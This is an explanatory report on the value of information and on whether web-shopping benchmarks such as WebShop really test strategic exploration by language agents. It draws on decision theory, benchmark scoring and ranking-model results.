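# Strategic information seeking by language agents: why web-shopping benchmarks may fail to test exploration

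## When it pays an agent to gather information

A language agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, such as searches, clicks or questions, and reading their results. A request rarely contains everything the agent needs, so the agent has to find out the rest or guess. Strategic information seeking means choosing what to find out, from which source and when to stop, based on how much the answer would improve the final decision. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and have credited several with testing this skill, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. Judging whether they do requires a standard for when information is worth having. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has offered one since the 1960s.

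### The agent's loop and three kinds of exploration

An agent works in a loop. It takes an action, its environment (a website, a database, a person at the other end of a chat) returns an observation, and both join the history that the model reads before it acts again. In the usual formal version, given in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the agent never sees the full state of its environment, so its policy assigns probabilities to the possible next actions based on everything it has observed, done and scored so far. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats tools such as a search box as part of the environment, and the agent knows about them only what their descriptions and outputs contain.

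*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the score depends only on the outcome, an agent that guessed correctly earns the same mark as one that found out the right answer.

Exploration, in what follows, means actions taken for what they reveal. The word covers three rather different activities:

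- **Searching.** The agent looks through a catalogue or the web for candidates it does not yet know about.
- **Inspecting and trying.** The agent opens a product page, runs a program or presses a button to see what happens. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) points out that some answers depend on an intervention nobody has tried yet, and longer reasoning cannot supply them. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026) the agent first roams its environment without any task, learns the layout, the preconditions of actions and the ways they fail, and carries a summary into the real attempt.
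- **Asking.** A person holds a fact that no catalogue contains, such as a budget or a dislike of wool.

None of these can replace the others. An agent cannot find out the model of the shopper's phone by searching the shop, or what is in stock by asking the shopper. Benchmarks also differ in where the missing information is. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) analysed 19,022 steps from τ-bench, in which agents serve airline and retail customers, and found that 89.1% of the missing information was in the world (databases, policies, availability) and only 10.9% was with the user. An agent could presumably do well on τ-bench while being poor at asking questions.

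Not every click is exploration. A WebShop agent may open another product because its choice depends on a fact it has not seen, or because that is the action that usually comes next. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a row of x's and left the history and the available actions in place. Without a description of what to buy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still issued ordinary shop actions in 94.6% of its WebShop responses. Searches and clicks in a transcript are therefore weak evidence that the agent is seeking information.

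### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much learning an answer before acting is expected to improve the final result. The agent has to weigh this against the effort of getting the answer. Suppose a shopper asks for a charging cable without naming the phone, and two cables in the shop fit the request. The agent gives the USB-C cable a 0.6 probability of being right and the Lightning cable 0.4. The right purchase scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0.

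If the agent buys now, it should take the USB-C cable, which will be wrong four times in ten, for an expected score of 0.6. If it first asks which socket the phone has, and the shopper answers correctly, it will always buy the right cable, for an expected score of 1.0. Asking therefore raises the expected score by 0.4, and the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is smaller than that. If the penalty is larger, it should buy the USB-C cable without asking.

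If the shopper had written "a USB-C cable", the agent could expect 1.0 with or without asking, so the question would have zero value and a good agent would not ask it. That request is fully specified, because it contains everything the agent needs to recognise a correct result. The shopper's original wording is an underspecified request.

The general formula, in the form that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give it for a question *q*, is

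$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_{y}p(y)\,V(b_y)\;-\;V(b)$$

Here *b* is the agent's current belief and *V(b)* is the expected score of the best action under that belief. The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, each weighted by its probability *p(y)*. The belief after hearing *y* is *b*<sub>*y*</sub>. The agent subtracts the penalty for asking each question from that question's value, then asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive. Otherwise, it acts. If there are no exact probabilities, a language model can estimate them.

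Small changes to the example can greatly change the value of asking. If the shopper is unsure about the phone and names the right socket only eight times in ten, asking raises the expected score to 0.8, so the question is worth 0.2. If the shopper is right only six times in ten, the question is worth nothing, because the answer "Lightning" leaves the two cables equally likely to be right, and after "USB-C" the agent buys what it would have bought anyway. If the shop also stocks a more expensive cable with both plugs, which scores 0.9 with either phone, the agent can expect 0.9 without asking, and a reliable answer adds only 0.1.

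People seem to make roughly this trade. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can recite the whole menu, which is safe but tedious, name one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wants. With a long menu, participants asked more often when the customer's taste was uncertain. With a short menu, uncertainty made no credible difference to asking, and they recited everything instead. A second experiment varied how serious a mistake would be, for example opening the wrong kitchen cabinet or breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. More serious mistakes raised the rated likelihood of a clarifying question by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, while the presence of any doubt raised it by about 20. Going from two possible cabinets to three had no further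 effect, which the theory would not predict.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the theory in 1961 for statisticians deciding whether an experiment is worth running, and Ronald Howard's 1966 work is the other standard reference. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms finds an earlier version in two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. Skyrms also sets out a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967, which says that information can never lower the expected score if gathering it carries no penalty. An agent that asks first can choose a different action for each answer or the same one every time, while an agent that acts now must choose one action to cover every possible answer. The gain from asking is zero only if every answer leads to the same action or the agent is already certain of the answer.

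A language agent can violate the theorem's conditions. One condition is that gathering information must not change the thing being investigated. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. An agent that presses "buy" to find out whether an order would go through has a similar problem, because it places the order if the test succeeds. The agent must also be sure that it will interpret the answer correctly and then choose the best action given that answer. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent that doubts its own updating can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. This is a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that asks the right question but then buys the wrong cable scores no better than one that never asked.

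### Information that changes nothing

Many methods for choosing questions measure uncertainty instead. Expected information gain is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the answer changes the decision. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Lindley introduced the measure in 1956, drawing on Claude Shannon's information theory, and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to guide a decision.

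In the cable shop, the question about the socket removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty, slightly under one because the odds are not even. The agent could also ask whether the cable is a present. If yes and no are equally likely, the answer removes a whole bit, but it cannot change the purchase, since the same cable is right either way. An agent that ranked its questions by bits would ask about the present first. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives a similar example from recruiting, where asking whether a candidate would relocate and asking whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea can each yield one bit.

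| Case in the cable shop | Expected score now | Expected score after the answer | Value of information | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which socket? Shopper always right | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
| Which socket? Shopper right 8 times in 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.27 bits |
| Which socket? Shopper right 6 times in 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.03 bits |
| Which socket? Two-plug cable in stock, shopper always right | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.97 bits |
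| Is it a present? | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 bit |

Information gain can still differ from the value of information when the agent counts only uncertainty about which cable is right, although this restriction does resolve the example of the present. The two-plug cable cuts the value of the socket question by three quarters but leaves its information gain at 0.97 bits. Information gain also doesn't reflect the stakes. Dong and colleagues score a correctly guessed animal at 1 and a correct medical diagnosis at 10, so equal uncertainty in the two games would mean equal bits but a tenfold difference in value. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) similarly concludes that when language models send each other messages, a query can identify the recipient well and still have no value, because the best message stays the same.

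Value of information applies only when there is a decision to make. De Lima and Yang object that a journalist or an oral historian may have no decision in mind, and that a candidate's unexpected remark about having worked at NASA can be worth following up before anyone knows how it will be useful. The objection is fair for interviews but weaker for shopping, where the task ends in a purchase.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that separates useful information from information that is merely new. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses, in which an operator knows things that the records omit. An optimisation program computes the value of each hidden fact, defined as the loss that the safest plan can still suffer if the agent does not know whether the fact holds. This measure is related to the value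 of information, but it considers the worst case and uses no probabilities. Many of the facts that matter have a "twin" that sounds just as important but has a value of zero. In one task, the best plan changes because vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but the requirement that vehicle 2 be back by 10:40 has no effect on it. In another, about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best attainable profit but does not change the best blend, so the agent gains nothing by learning it in time.

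The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. The deadline for vehicle 1 is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other hidden facts. A limit on ride times is worth 0 to the first agent and 0.141 to the second. An agent that values its questions one at a time can therefore overlook a fact that is useful only in combination with others.

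Before submitting their first plan, the three models that asked questions regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. On the larger of the tasks with exact values, this small difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol readily asked questions there but chose them poorly. It asked 11.2 per task, more than on any of the textbook-sized sets, and learned 37% of the relevant facts.

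### Floor, ceiling and the least a test must contain

Three scores show how much an agent gains by exploring. The floor is its score when it cannot obtain the missing information. The ceiling is its score when it has all of that information at the start. In between lies its score when it may go and look or ask. From these follows the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{\text{score when the agent may seek information}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

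This report introduces the fraction to compare tests that score differently; it is not a standard measure in the field. In the cable shop, the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 1.0, so an agent that averages 0.8 has closed half the gap. The raw score of 0.8 looks better, but the agent would have earned three quarters of it without asking any questions.

Dividing by the gap between floor and ceiling matters when agents differ in basic competence. Tang and colleagues report the asking gap, which is the ceiling minus the actual result. It is almost the same for GPT-6.1 Sol (0.57) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.56). But GPT-6.1 Sol loses 0.03 of the attainable score when it knows everything and 0.60 when it has to ask, while DeepSeek loses 0.26 and 0.82. They don't report a floor, but it is probably close to zero, since GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked anything, lost 0.98. If the floor is zero, GPT-6.1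 Sol closes about 41% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and DeepSeek about 24%.

The share can be negative if an agent asks a question and then misinterprets the answer. It means very little when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal, because the agent had little to find out.

A test of information seeking must therefore withhold some information from the agent. Dong and colleagues had to modify WebShop to do this, for example by shortening the request "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" to "buy a t-shirt". Tang and colleagues also check whether a plan that is optimal on the incomplete records would still be optimal under the true conditions, because if it would, an agent could do well without asking.

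The agent must also be able to get the missing information, but not too easily. The operator in Ask2Decide answers only questions about a specific object, because "any other constraints?" would otherwise bring out every fact at once. In most such tests the operator is a simulated user, a program (usually a language model) that holds the hidden information and answers the agent's questions. These programs tend to reveal information readily. After a wrong plan, an ordinary simulated operator withheld the correcting fact in 7% of its replies, compared with 43% for human operators. Feedback also reveals information. GLM-5.3 Flash cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator had rejected its plans, though it still asked almost no questions. Tang and colleagues therefore judge asking by the first plan alone.

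Finally, the benchmark must penalise or limit information gathering. Otherwise the best policy is to ask about everything, and the test cannot distinguish an agent that chooses its questions well from one that works through a list. The benchmark can deduct points for each question or set a cap, such as the 15 operator messages that Ask2Decide allows. Whether a question is worth the penalty depends on the alternative. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, note that acting first may be better where a user can easily correct a wrong action. A penalty or cap also has little effect if asking is always right. Anthropic advises testing both the cases where a behaviour should occur and those where it should not, which here means including some fully specified requests. An agent that asks every time would score well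 on a benchmark made up only of vague requests, even if it would also ask about the socket after a shopper had written "USB-C".

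## WebShop: what the benchmark asks of an agent

In WebShop, an agent reads an instruction, looks for a matching product and buys it. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists "strategic exploration" among the abilities the task demands. The agent has no shopper to question, so it can explore only in the shop itself.

### The shop

WebShop contains 1,181,436 products copied from Amazon in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. Each product has a title, a price and some descriptive text, and some have options such as size or colour. Each also has hidden attributes, short phrases such as "waterproof" or "soft sole" that the scoring program uses and the agent never sees as labels. The 670 attributes come from characteristic word pairs extracted from the titles and descriptions, with the meaningless ones removed by hand. An average product has about three. Since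 the attributes come from the product text, an agent can often infer them by reading it.

The shop has four types of page:

| Page | What it shows | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A search bar | Type a query |
| Results | Ten products at a time | Open a product, turn the page, return to the search bar |
| Item | Title, price and options | Choose an option, open further details, go back, buy |
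| Item detail | More text about the product | Go back to the item page or the search bar |

An attempt ends when the agent buys a product. Agents read a stripped-down text version of WebShop's pages, while human shoppers used ordinary web pages. Images make little difference because the instructions and scoring use only text. An agent that Yao and colleagues trained without images succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 29.0% for one trained with them.

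The search engine uses BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. It compares the query with each product's title, description, overview and options, and returns the top 50 products on five pages. The same query always gives the same results. BM25 does not match synonyms, so a search for "66 inches in width" may miss a product whose seller wrote 66"w.

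Real shops offer information that WebShop lacks. In the thesis *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World*, Yang (2023), one of WebShop's creators, asked 75 people to complete a task and say what useful information was missing. They most often named customer reviews (53 mentions), similar products (41) and frequently asked questions (37). Yang then added a page for reviews.

### Writing the instructions

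WebShop has 12,087 instructions, averaging about 16 words. Crowd workers wrote each one for 15 cents while looking at a form that showed the title, category, attributes and options of the product the agent was supposed to find. They had to include at least one attribute and one option, tick the ones they had used, and avoid copying too much of the title. According to the form, a good instruction should enable the assistant to find the intended product.

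The worked example on the form is a packet of eye patches whose title includes the words "Hyaluronic Acid", "Collagen", "Eye Patches" and "Dark Circles". The sample instruction describes a large, blue hyaluronic acid collagen eye patch that is effective for dark circles. Nearly every informative word in the instruction also appears in the title, except the size and colour, which are options on the product's page.

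The instruction ends with a price limit above the target's price, usually in a clause such as "and price lower than 50.00 dollars". The program checks the purchase only against attributes, options and a price limit that the instruction is meant to contain, so the request is fully specified or close to it. Asking the shopper a question therefore usually wouldn't help the agent, which is why Dong and colleagues shortened the requests.

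Some instructions include a detail so unusual that it could identify the product by itself. *webshop state reward pairs*, a published set of purchases with their scores, includes a request for window film "in the color 91768059675860000". No shopper would ask for a colour by that number, but a keyword search engine can match it exactly. The buyer in that record chose a different film and scored 0.25. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might use an unusual option as a cue and ignore the rest of the instruction. By contrast, attributes such as "easy to use" fit a great many products.

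### Scoring a purchase

The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 when it buys:

$$r=r_{\text{type}}\times\frac{\text{attributes matched}+\text{options matched}+\text{price met}}{\text{attributes requested}+\text{options requested}+1}$$

"Price met" is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. The type score, *r*<sub>type</sub>, reduces the reward for a product of the wrong kind. For example, plant-based meat and butter can both be cruelty-free and come in packs of two. Without the type score, an agent asked to buy one could be rewarded for buying the other as if it were the right product.

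Yao and colleagues give the example of a shopper who wants black-and-blue sneakers for rainy weather, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. The program translates this into two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price, so the denominator is four. Four imagined purchases would score as follows:

| Purchase | Type score | Attributes | Colour | Price | Reward |
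|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue, $75 | 1 | 2 of 2 | Yes | Yes | 4/4 = 1 |
| The same sneakers, but the agent never clicks the colour | 1 | 2 of 2 | No | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Waterproof, hard-soled sneakers in plain black, $75 | 1 | 1 of 2 | No | Yes | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| A waterproof bag for shoes, $15 | 0.1 | 1 of 2 | No | Yes | 0.1 × 2/4 = 0.05 |

WebShop reports two figures. The average score is the mean reward multiplied by 100, and the success rate is the percentage of purchases with a reward of exactly 1. An agent that made these four purchases would have an average score of 57.5 but a success rate of only 25%. The average score includes partial credit, and an agent can earn a good deal of it by buying something cheap of roughly the right kind. A purchase succeeds only if it matches every detail in the instruction, but it need not be the product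 the worker was looking at. For example, any red shirt succeeds if the instruction specifies only a red shirt.

The type score depends mainly on how many nouns the titles of the purchased and target products share. The rule printed in the paper's appendix seems to contain a mistake, because read literally it would halve the reward for a product in the right category with a similar title. The scored purchases in *webshop state reward pairs* fit a more sensible rule. Under that rule, the type score is 0 if the titles share no nouns, 0.1 if they share very few, 0.5 if the overlap is weak and the categories also don't match, and 1 otherwise.

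The program also scores attributes incorrectly. One recorded buyer was asked for kosher sea salt, bought a bag labelled "Gourmet Kosher Sea Salt" and received 0.5, because the one attribute that counted did not match. Another was asked for an "o neck" blouse, bought a top with "V Neck" in its title and received full marks, presumably because the program did not check the neckline.

Errors of the first kind seem to be more common. When Yao and colleagues re-scored 100 purchases by their best human shoppers and accepted synonyms, the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9. For 100 purchases by average workers, it rose only from 74.9 to 76.3. Yang later wrote a scoring program that recognises synonyms and searches the whole product text, and it gave the best shoppers 87.7. Faulty matching therefore explains part of the gap between these people's scores and a perfect score.

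WebShop's reward formula does not penalize searching or clicking. An agent that opens forty products before it buys the right one gets the same reward as an agent that opens only that one. WebShop can therefore measure whether an agent found a suitable product, but not whether it stopped looking at a sensible point.

### Results in 2022 and since

Yao and colleagues tested their agents on 500 instructions. The simplest agent, the rule baseline, pastes the whole instruction into the search bar and buys the first result without choosing any options. The imitation-learning agent combines two language models trained on human shopping sessions. One writes the search query from the instruction, and the other picks what to click. A third agent starts with the same two models and trains the click model further by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the reward.

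| Shopper | Average score | Success rate | Attributes | Options | Type | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.6 | 9.6% | 66.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% | 69.3 | 45.2 | 86.4 | 84.0 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 74.0 | 38.9 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 81.8 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 97.7 |

The last four columns show how well each shopper did on the separate parts of the reward, out of 100. Reinforcement learning raised the average score and slightly lowered the success rate, so which agent ranks higher can depend on which of the two measures is used.

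The rule baseline never selects an option, even when the right colour is on the page it has opened. Some of the 36 points between its average score and the experts' therefore come from not selecting visible options, which has little to do with missing information. For this reason, the baseline should not be treated as a floor in the sense of the previous section.

The trained agents also worked on the real Amazon site, where the imitation-learning agent succeeded on 27% of 100 instructions, close to its rate in WebShop. Crowd workers succeeded on 65%.

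These scores are now out of date. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small language models to success rates of 80.2% and 82.6%, far above the human experts' 59.6%. Another training method, *TAPO* (2026), reached 77.9%. Models without such training did much worse in Du and colleagues' comparison. GPT-4o scored 23.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.9%, but both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

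Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) ran WebShop with only 100,000 products and 1,021 instructions, a configuration that the original code supports. That code also sets prices and price limits at random on start-up unless the experimenter fixes them. The step limit matters too. With a limit of 15, one agent ran out of steps in 80% of its attempts, and the study raised the limit to 25.

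### The case for strategic exploration

Yao and colleagues argue that a shopper often cannot find the right product with one search and one click. The first query may use the wrong words, the first product may not come in the right size, and a product that looked mediocre may turn out to be the best once the shopper has seen the others. The shopper then has to reword the search, compare products and remember where the best one was.

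As evidence, they searched for the exact text of the instructions. The target product was on the first page of results nearly a third of the time, but more than half the time it was not among the 50 results. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, since other products can also earn full marks.

Their other evidence comes from crowd workers. The researchers selected 13 in a qualifying test and called the best seven "experts". One task was to buy white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that were easy to install. The worker first searched for "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height white shades" and opened a product by a brand called Calyx. It evidently did not suit, because the worker then searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades". Sellers often abbreviate measurements, so the words "inches", "width" and "height" in the first query had probably been steering the search engine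 towards the wrong products. The worker opened a shade by Milin, selected the size 66"w x 66"h and a white cordless blackout version, and bought it. The purchase took eight actions and earned a reward of 1.

The agent trained with reinforcement learning took three actions on the same task. It searched for white blackout shades "65 inches in width and 66 inches in height", opened a product and bought it without choosing a size or colour, for a reward of 0.2. It got the width wrong and did not try to check or correct the mistake.

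The worker's detour was exploration, because the worker learned something from the failed search about how the shop describes its products and used it to write a better query. But the instruction had already given the colour and both measurements, so the search added no information about what the shopper wanted.

In a second session, the task was to buy a hand-painted pillow cover, 20 by 20 inches, in a style called "gingko light". The worker opened a product, read its description and overview, looked at several others, then returned to the first and bought it, earning a reward of 1 after 17 actions. The agent typed almost the same query, bought a different product and earned 0.25. Looking at the alternatives did not change the worker's purchase, but it may still have been worthwhile, because the worker could not know beforehand that the first product would remain the best.

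Less successful workers behaved more like the agent. In two failed sessions that Yao and colleagues reproduce, the worker searched once, opened a product whose title looked right and bought it although it lacked some of the requested details. One worker, asked to find a stained-glass wall lamp with a bronze finish, scored 0.33. The researchers attribute this behavior to impatience and say that an expert would have gone back and refined the search.

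People who explore more may well shop better, but the workers had written guidance that told them to explore. It warned them against pasting the whole instruction into the search bar or always clicking the first item, advised them to refine their queries until promising products appeared, and said that they would have to "hack the search engine a little bit". Their sessions show that exploration can help, but are weak evidence of how much exploration the task requires.

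The averages are less dramatic than the examples. According to Yao and colleagues, experts visited 11.3 pages, opened 1.9 products and made 1.4 searches per task. The imitation-learning agent visited 9.4 pages, opened 1.6 products and made 1.3 searches, but succeeded only half as often. The small differences in how much they explored can hardly explain such a large difference in success, though the experts may have explored more cleverly.

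The experts' largest advantage was in choosing options, where they scored 73.9 and the agent 45.2. Exploration may explain part of this gap, because a shopper who settles on the first product may find that it does not come in the right size. But an agent also loses these points when it fails to recognise the right option on the page, for example because the seller has worded it differently. Rewording the search seems to matter less. When the researchers made the imitation-learning agent search for the exact text of the instruction, its average score and success rate each fell by only about three points. The experts also seldom reworded their searches, and in 74.8% of their sessions they searched only once.

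## How one search and a ranking model solve WebShop

In *ChatShop*, Chen, Wiseman and Dhingra (2024) tested whether WebShop requires exploration. They built a shopper that makes no strategic choices about what to look at. It pastes the instruction into the search bar once, reads all 50 results and picks the product that a small ranking model scores highest. It picked a product worth full marks for 78.3% of instructions, whereas human experts succeeded on 59.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that WebShop mainly tests whether an agent can match an instruction to a product description, and they redesign the task so that the agent has something to ask.

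### Why one search is enough

Every product in WebShop appears first as a short title in a list of results and then in full on its own page, and all these pages work the same way. A script can therefore click on each result in turn and save the text, producing a list of product descriptions. The same script would not work on a site where a visitor has to understand one page to know which link to follow next.

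Because the instruction is complete or nearly so, Chen and colleagues infer that a program can judge each product separately by comparing the product's text with the instruction. For example, whether one pair of sneakers is waterproof does not depend on whether another pair is. Yao and colleagues had listed comparing products and remembering the best one among WebShop's challenges, but if the judgements are independent, the program only has to pick the product with the highest of 50 scores.

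This only works if the 50 results include a suitable product. Chen and colleagues searched for the exact text of each instruction and found at least one full-reward product among the results 86.8% of the time. The same kind of search misses the product the worker wrote the instruction for more than half the time. If the two samples of instructions are similar, then in more than a third of tasks the results lack that product but include another that earns full reward.

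### The ranking model

Chen and colleagues built their ranking model on BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns text into numbers instead of writing replies. The model reads the instruction together with one product's text, so it can relate the words of one to the words of the other, and a final layer turns the result into a single score. Training compares the products in each list two at a time and tries to reduce this penalty:

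$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\;1+(1-2\,\mathbb{1}\{y_i>y_j\})(\hat{y}_i-\hat{y}_j)\bigr)$$

Here *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the reward that product *i* would earn, and *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's score for it. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if product *i* earns more than product *j*, and 0 otherwise. When product *i* earns more, the penalty is zero if the model scores it at least one point above product *j*. If the lead is less than one point, the penalty is one minus the lead.

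If the model gives 2.0 to the waterproof, soft-soled sneakers that earn full marks and 1.4 to the hard-soled pair that earns half, the lead is 0.6. Each comparison of the two then adds a penalty of 0.4, and training pushes the scores further apart. The formula uses only the order of the rewards, so it penalizes confusing a perfect product with a nearly perfect one as much as confusing it with a useless one. An additional penalty pushes the worker's original product to the top whenever it is in the list.

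The model's choices averaged a reward of 87.2 on WebShop's development set, which has 1,000 instructions separate from the 500 used for testing. Human experts averaged 82.1 on the test set. If the 86.8% also refers to the development set, the model chose a full-reward product about nine times out of ten when the list contained one. In that case, more failures came from the search (13.2% of instructions) than from the ranking (8.5%).

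### Similar evidence in the original paper

Yao and colleagues had already measured how much depends on the search. They built what they call a choice oracle, a program that can see the hidden attributes and the reward function. Given a search query, it goes through every result, tries every combination of options and buys whatever earns the most. This takes hundreds or thousands of steps per task. They ran it on the 500 test instructions with four kinds of query:

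| Query given to the choice oracle | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text of the instruction | 94.9 | 85.4% |
| Written by the imitation-learning agent | 94.5 | 84.2% |
| Human experts' first query | 94.5 | 85.6% |
| Human experts' last query | 95.5 | 87.8% |

The oracle's success rate of 85.4% is close to Chen and colleagues' 86.8% because both figures measure how often the results contain something that can earn full marks. The rule baseline uses the same query as the oracle but succeeds on only 9.6% of tasks, so the whole difference comes from choosing among the results and their options. Yao and colleagues also concluded that choosing was a major bottleneck, but their oracle knew the answers, so it could not show whether an ordinary model could choose well. Chen and colleagues' ranker saw rewards only during training and still achieved most of what the oracle did.

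The experts' last query beats the pasted instruction by only 2.4 percentage points on average. The experts searched more than once in only a quarter of their sessions, so the rise from 85.6% with their first query to 87.8% with their last must come from that quarter, where it amounts to nearly nine points. The oracle also reads all 50 results, so it benefits less from a query that moves a suitable product to the top of the list than a shopper who opens only one or two. Rewording a search is therefore useful in WebShop, but an agent can do without it if it reads many results.

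Yao and colleagues also found that training an agent on WebShop's reward with reinforcement learning raised its average score slightly and shortened its average session from 9.4 pages to 4.8 (4.5 elsewhere in the paper). The agent opened fewer products and made fewer searches. The researchers describe the trained agent as more "greedy" and less "exploratory", and suggest adding a bonus for exploration.

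The agent's sessions became shorter, but it also became worse at choosing options. Training seems to have removed some useful clicks along with the wasted ones. Even so, an agent can raise its average score in WebShop by exploring less, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to reward exploration.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

The ranker's lead over the human experts is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues left out the choice of options, which they said "merely requires exact string matching". The human experts had to choose options, and this was their weakest category. Yao and colleagues disagree that the matching is exact, since sellers often word an option differently from the instruction. A ranker that also had to choose the options would probably score below 78.3%.

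The ranker also had the advantage of training on WebShop's own rewards, so it could pick up which wordings the scoring program accepts. The workers were shopping for products that a person would consider suitable. When Yao and colleagues re-scored expert purchases and accepted synonyms, those purchases averaged 89.9, slightly above the ranker's 87.2.

The "expert" average also combines workers whose results varied widely. The best worker scored 87.4 on average and succeeded 69.5% of the time, while the worst of the group scored 45.8 and succeeded 10% of the time. The best worker's average score equals the ranker's, even with the options included.

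Finally, people spend time on every product they open. Yao and colleagues paid workers 70 cents per completed session, however long it took, so a worker who opened more products earned less per hour and would have had little reason to read 50 product pages. In a separate test on the real Amazon site, people needed an average of 815 seconds per task, and the agents needed less than eight.

This makes "better than human experts" a poor summary of the result, but it doesn't support the claim that WebShop requires strategic exploration. The stronger evidence against that claim is that the ranker does so well with a single search and no plan.

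### Free looking

The ranker explores a lot in the sense that it inspects far more products than the experts did, but it never chooses which pages to open or when to stop.

An agent in WebShop has no reason to be selective about what it reads, because looking at more pages doesn't lower its reward. By Good's theorem, reading everything is therefore a sensible policy, and even a perfectly strategic agent could adopt it. In that case, we can't use the reward to tell the agent from a script.

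A small penalty for opening products would change this. Suppose each opened product subtracted 0.01 from the reward, where a perfect purchase earns 1. The ranker opens 50 products, so its average reward would fall from 0.872 to about 0.37. The rule baseline, which opens one product and buys it, would average about 0.45. The experts would overtake the ranker at a penalty of just over 0.001 per product. These figures are rough, because the ranker did not have to choose options and was given different instructions, but they show how much its success depends on opening products without penalty.

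A limit on the number of steps has a similar effect. Many current studies allow 15 actions per attempt, which is too few to open 50 products one by one, so in principle the agent has to choose which ones to open. Whether the limit matters in practice depends on how many actions the agent needs.

### What WebShop does measure

An agent that does well in WebShop can match a shopper's wording to a seller's. It recognises that a shoe described as good in the rain should be waterproof, finds the relevant phrase in a long description and picks the right size and colour from a list. It also has to issue valid actions and complete the purchase. These useful skills carry over to other shops to some extent. On eBay, the two agents that Yao and colleagues trained in WebShop each succeeded on 21% of 100 instructions without further training, compared with 7% for the rule baseline and 40% for people.

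The rule baseline did better on Amazon, where it succeeded 19% of the time, twice its rate in WebShop. Yao and colleagues attribute this to Amazon's better search engine. The baseline's attribute score was lower on Amazon, but its option score was 38.0 instead of zero, so Amazon's results apparently often led straight to the right size or colour. A better search engine can therefore raise an agent's score even if the agent explores in the same way.

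WebShop can also help researchers compare training methods. It takes few resources to run and scores purchases automatically. It gives a reward only at the end, which makes it hard to work out which earlier actions deserve credit. A method that learns faster on WebShop may well be better, but a higher score does not necessarily mean better exploration.

### WebShop in 2025 and 2026

Some papers still repeat the original description of WebShop. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), which came out after *ChatShop* (2024), lists "strategically exploring diverse page types" among the benchmark's challenges. Others treat WebShop as a test of acting on incomplete information. In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent to write down what it believes about its surroundings before each action, and reward it when later observations confirm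 those beliefs. The agent reached a success rate of 75.1%.

Much of the recent work builds on Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. Their method, GiGPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the actions it took from the same page. This shows which actions helped, whereas the older method GRPO compares only whole attempts. GiGPO improved WebShop results by more than 9% over GRPO. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) linked the pages from all attempts in one graph and reached 78.3%, in fewer turns than GRPO.

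Some studies have also made the shop much smaller. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) and *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) both use a catalogue of 1,000 products. One search can return 5% of that catalogue, compared with about one product in 24,000 in the full shop, so finding a suitable product in the smaller shop hardly tests searching.

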